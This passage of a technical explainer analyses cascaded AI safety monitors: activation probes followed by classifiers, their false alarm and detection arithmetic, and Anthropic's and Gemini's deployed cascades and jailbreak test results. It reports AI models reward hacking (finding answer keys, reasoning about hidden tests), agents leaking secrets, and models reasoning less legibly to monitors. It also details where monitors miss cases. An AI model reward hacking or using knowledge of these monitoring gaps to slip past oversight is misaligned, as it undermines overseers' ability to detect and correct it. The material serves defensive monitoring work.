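The probe above, set to a 5.5% false alarm rate, could pass its alarms to a second check that flags 1% of the innocent cases it receives and 90% of the harmful ones. The combined system would have a false alarm rate of 0.055% and detect 69% of harmful cases, about four times as many as the probe alone detects at that false alarm rate. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, 11% of the combined system's alarms would be real, compared with 3% for the probe alone at the same false alarm rate.

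The combined detection rate cannot exceed the probe's own rate, t₁, because the second check never receives the harmful cases the probe misses. It therefore makes sense to set the probe's threshold by how many misses are acceptable, and only then see whether the second check can handle the volume of alarms. However loose that threshold is, the combined false alarm rate cannot exceed the rate the second check would have if it ran on all traffic.

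### Errors that both stages share

The rate f₂ is the second check's false alarm rate on innocent exchanges that the probe has already flagged. These are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so measuring the second check on ordinary traffic underestimates f₂. In the following example, 1% of innocent exchanges are professional biology, which is hard for both monitors to classify.

| Innocent exchanges | Share of traffic | Probe flags | Second check flags | Both flag |
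|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biology | 1% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |

Each monitor flags about 1% of innocent traffic. If their errors were independent, both would flag 0.01%, but the actual figure is 25 times that. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and each monitor independently detecting 90% of true cases, precision is 3%, compared with 45% if the false alarms were also independent. In the example, the two monitors' errors are independent within each group, so the whole loss arises because both have higher false alarm rates for the same people. Biologists account for 99% of the false alarms that remain after both checks.

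Unlike shared false alarms, shared misses do not make the combined system worse. If both checks must flag a case and each catches 90% of harmful cases, together they catch 81% when their misses are independent and 90% when they miss the same cases. The best second check for a probe therefore flags the same harmful cases but different innocent ones.

A builder has to run the second check on the probe's own false alarms to learn how many it would also flag, because separate error rates don't determine the overlap. On the 149 short hard negatives in the Gemini study, the selected probe flagged 10 and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 21. Those 21 could include all ten of the probe's false alarms or none of them. If the two made errors independently, the expected overlap would be one or two.

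### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to stop a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. In the first, a small text classifier screened every exchange and escalated about 10% of traffic to a text classifier three times its size. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost because it had to read all the traffic.

The second cascade, described as production-grade, replaces the small screening model with a linear probe. The probe uses almost no compute, so total compute is roughly proportional to the number of escalated exchanges. Lowering the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5% and removing the screening model cut total compute about eightfold.

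A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads each escalated exchange, but it has no simple veto. The system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. The formula f = f₁ × f₂ still holds, provided f₂ is the share of escalated innocent exchanges that the combined score flags.

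The reason to keep the probe's score in the sum is that it adds information. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than the two text classifiers together. But these tests used exchanges from people trying to extract harmful information, so they show whether the monitors miss the same attacks and provide little evidence about whether they share false alarms. Both monitors learned from the same kind of synthetic data, and the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so working scientists could well set off both stages.

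From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. The system therefore flagged about one in 110 escalated exchanges. At these rates, a service with a million exchanges a day would have 55,000 escalations and 500 flags a day, and the review team in the earlier example could read that many flags.

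The paper compares this system with its predecessors. Testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on many questions at once. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
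| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The flag rate fell by 87% or 32%, depending on which earlier figure one uses. The paper's text compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic paper reported for the previous generation. Its comparison table gives 0.073% for that generation. The table's figure may be for the version that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves for the comparison, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they don't say so.

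The flag rate was 0.050%, up from 0.036% for the cascade of two text classifiers. The probe clearly reduced the computation the system needed, but it is uncertain whether it also made the system more robust, since one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with the rates found for all three other systems.

### What a flag rate says about false alarms

The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flagged. It includes any correct alarms, and nobody can separate those out without labels. With base rate π, the flag rate is F = πt + (1 − π)f, and solving for the false alarm rate gives

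f = (F − πt)/(1 − π)

Any useful monitor flags a larger share of harmful exchanges than of all exchanges, so t is greater than F and f is at most F. Anthropic's result therefore means that, averaged over that month's traffic, the system flagged no more than 0.05% of innocent exchanges. The false alarm rate is lowest if the system caught every harmful exchange. If one exchange in 10,000 was harmful, the rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%, and if at least one in 2,000 was harmful, it could have been zero.

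Precision is πt/F, where π is the base rate, t is the detection rate and F is the fraction of exchanges flagged. It cannot exceed π/F. At a flag rate of 0.05%, that limit is 20% for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 2% for 1 in 100,000. The flag rate sets no lower limit on detection, since a monitor that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate.

A builder can estimate the false alarm rate from the flag rate by having people label a random sample of the flagged exchanges. If the flag rate is 0.05% and they judge 180 of 200 flagged exchanges to be innocent, the false alarm rate is about 0.9 × 0.05%, or 0.045%. Labelling ordinary traffic would be far less efficient, because a sample of 200 exchanges would probably contain no flagged ones.

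Misses are harder to count. Reviewers can find the second stage's misses by labelling exchanges that the probe escalated and the final score cleared. The probe's misses are in the 94.5% of traffic that only the probe examined. Even if the probe caught nothing, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of those exchanges to find one miss. Estimates of t₁ therefore have to come from test attacks.

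A builder who needs a guaranteed limit can apply the rank rule to the whole cascade. The builder runs every innocent task in the calibration sample through the cascade and gives the lowest possible score to any task the probe doesn't escalate. The limit then automatically accounts for errors the two stages share. It no longer holds if the monitored model or the second classifier changes.

### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

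Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to the second stage. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for cyberattack requests sends only the uncertain ones. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and asks a Gemini model about anything in between. If the probe puts a share u of innocent prompts above the upper threshold and a share m between the two, then

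f = u + m × f₂

The language model doesn't check prompts above the upper threshold, so f cannot fall below u, however good the model is. Skipping this check saves compute when attacks are common, because obvious attacks don't need it. When the harm is rare, it saves very little, and the highest-scoring prompts include the innocent ones whose scores a misleading topic raises most.

Deferring 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, though, running Flash on 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. The two figures may describe different settings, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average.

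The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The study also swept the thresholds on the test data itself, which probably makes the best setting look slightly better than it is. The large saving in compute is well supported, but the claim that a cascade is more accurate than the language model alone is much less certain.

As a second check, Flash had a lower weighted error, which combines false alarms and missed attacks, than the stronger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. Pro flagged fewer of the short hard negatives (6.7% compared with 14.1%) but missed more of the short attacks (16.0% compared with 8.6%). A service that mainly wanted to avoid flagging security professionals might still choose Pro.

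### How laboratories use these monitors in late 2026

Companies now use cascades to check the behaviour of their own agents as well as users' requests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of its internal monitoring system in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

One reason to use activations for the first check is that text may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, for which Lindsey writes, therefore considers monitors that inspect activations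 more urgent. It already bases some production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a cascade, such a tool only has to pick out cases that deserve a second check, though any case it misses will not get one.

A probe's mistakes matter less when it is used in training. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three strong open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. Its probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed.

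At such base rates, almost any monitor has high precision, but that precision would fall on tasks where hacking is rare. The high base rate also makes the false alarm rate hard to measure. When 96% of attempts are hacks, 1,000 attempts include only 40 innocent ones, and a monitor that flagged none of those 40 could still have a false alarm rate of about 7%.

The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a hack. The behaviour Goodfire describes includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest agent might also do. Goodfire computed its probing direction as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One was about computers that manufacturers tune to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that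 hid information it would need later. This is good evidence that the direction concerns cheating. But since those texts only discuss cheating, an agent that reviews code for shortcuts or warns its user about a faulty test might also set off the probe.

Goodfire proposes using alarms to pause training runs and to find broken environments or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Single alarms hardly matter for finding these environments and tasks. If one environment produces alarms in 90% of attempts and similar ones in 15%, it is worth inspecting, even if many of the alarms are false.

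### Choosing the response

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can lead to an automatic safeguard or a human review. The acceptable number of false alarms differs greatly between the two. The table compares four responses using invented but plausible costs. It assumes one task in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. A review costs $2 whether or not the alarm is real, while a refusal or a stop does damage only when the alarm is false.

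| Response | Cost | Value if the alarm is real | Precision needed | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the task | $0.001 | $100 | 0.001% | no limit |
| Human review | $2 | $1,000 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Refuse the request | $20 | $1,000 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Stop an agent | $200 | $500 | 29% | 0.02% |

A log entry is worth less than a refusal because it helps only after the harm. Stopping an agent needs by far the highest precision because a false alarm destroys hours of unfinished work, and a correct one may come after the agent has done half the damage, so its value in the table is only $500. An earlier alarm would be worth more, but the monitor would have less evidence.

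Staff numbers usually limit human review more than cost does. A false alarm rate of 4% would produce 40,000 false alarms from a million tasks. The value of preventing a harm can also matter more than everything else in the table. If it were $1 million instead of $1,000, refusal would be worthwhile at a precision of 0.002%, so Anthropic can defend refusing requests on weapons of mass destruction even if only a few of its flags are correct.

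These requirements apply to the average alarm, but alarms just above the threshold are less likely to be real. For the probe with an AUROC of 0.95, at a false alarm rate of 1% and the same base rate, 0.5% of all alarms are real, which is enough to justify a $2 review. Only 0.15% of the alarms right at the threshold are real, so reviewing those loses money. To deal with this, a builder can check the precision of each range of scores separately and respond to each range differently, for example by logging the lowest-scoring alarms, reviewing the middle ones and refusing the requests that score highest.

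Pausing an agent is often a better first response to an alarm than stopping it. Stopping at every alarm from Raghav's probe would have ended most of the episodes in which the agent kept its secret. Pausing for a few seconds while a second model read the transcript would have delayed those episodes two or three times each, and the agent could not have sent the secret during a pause. The second model needs to know what the operator allows, because the probe also flagged permitted disclosures. Without that information, the model cannot tell whether an agent handing over a password has permission.
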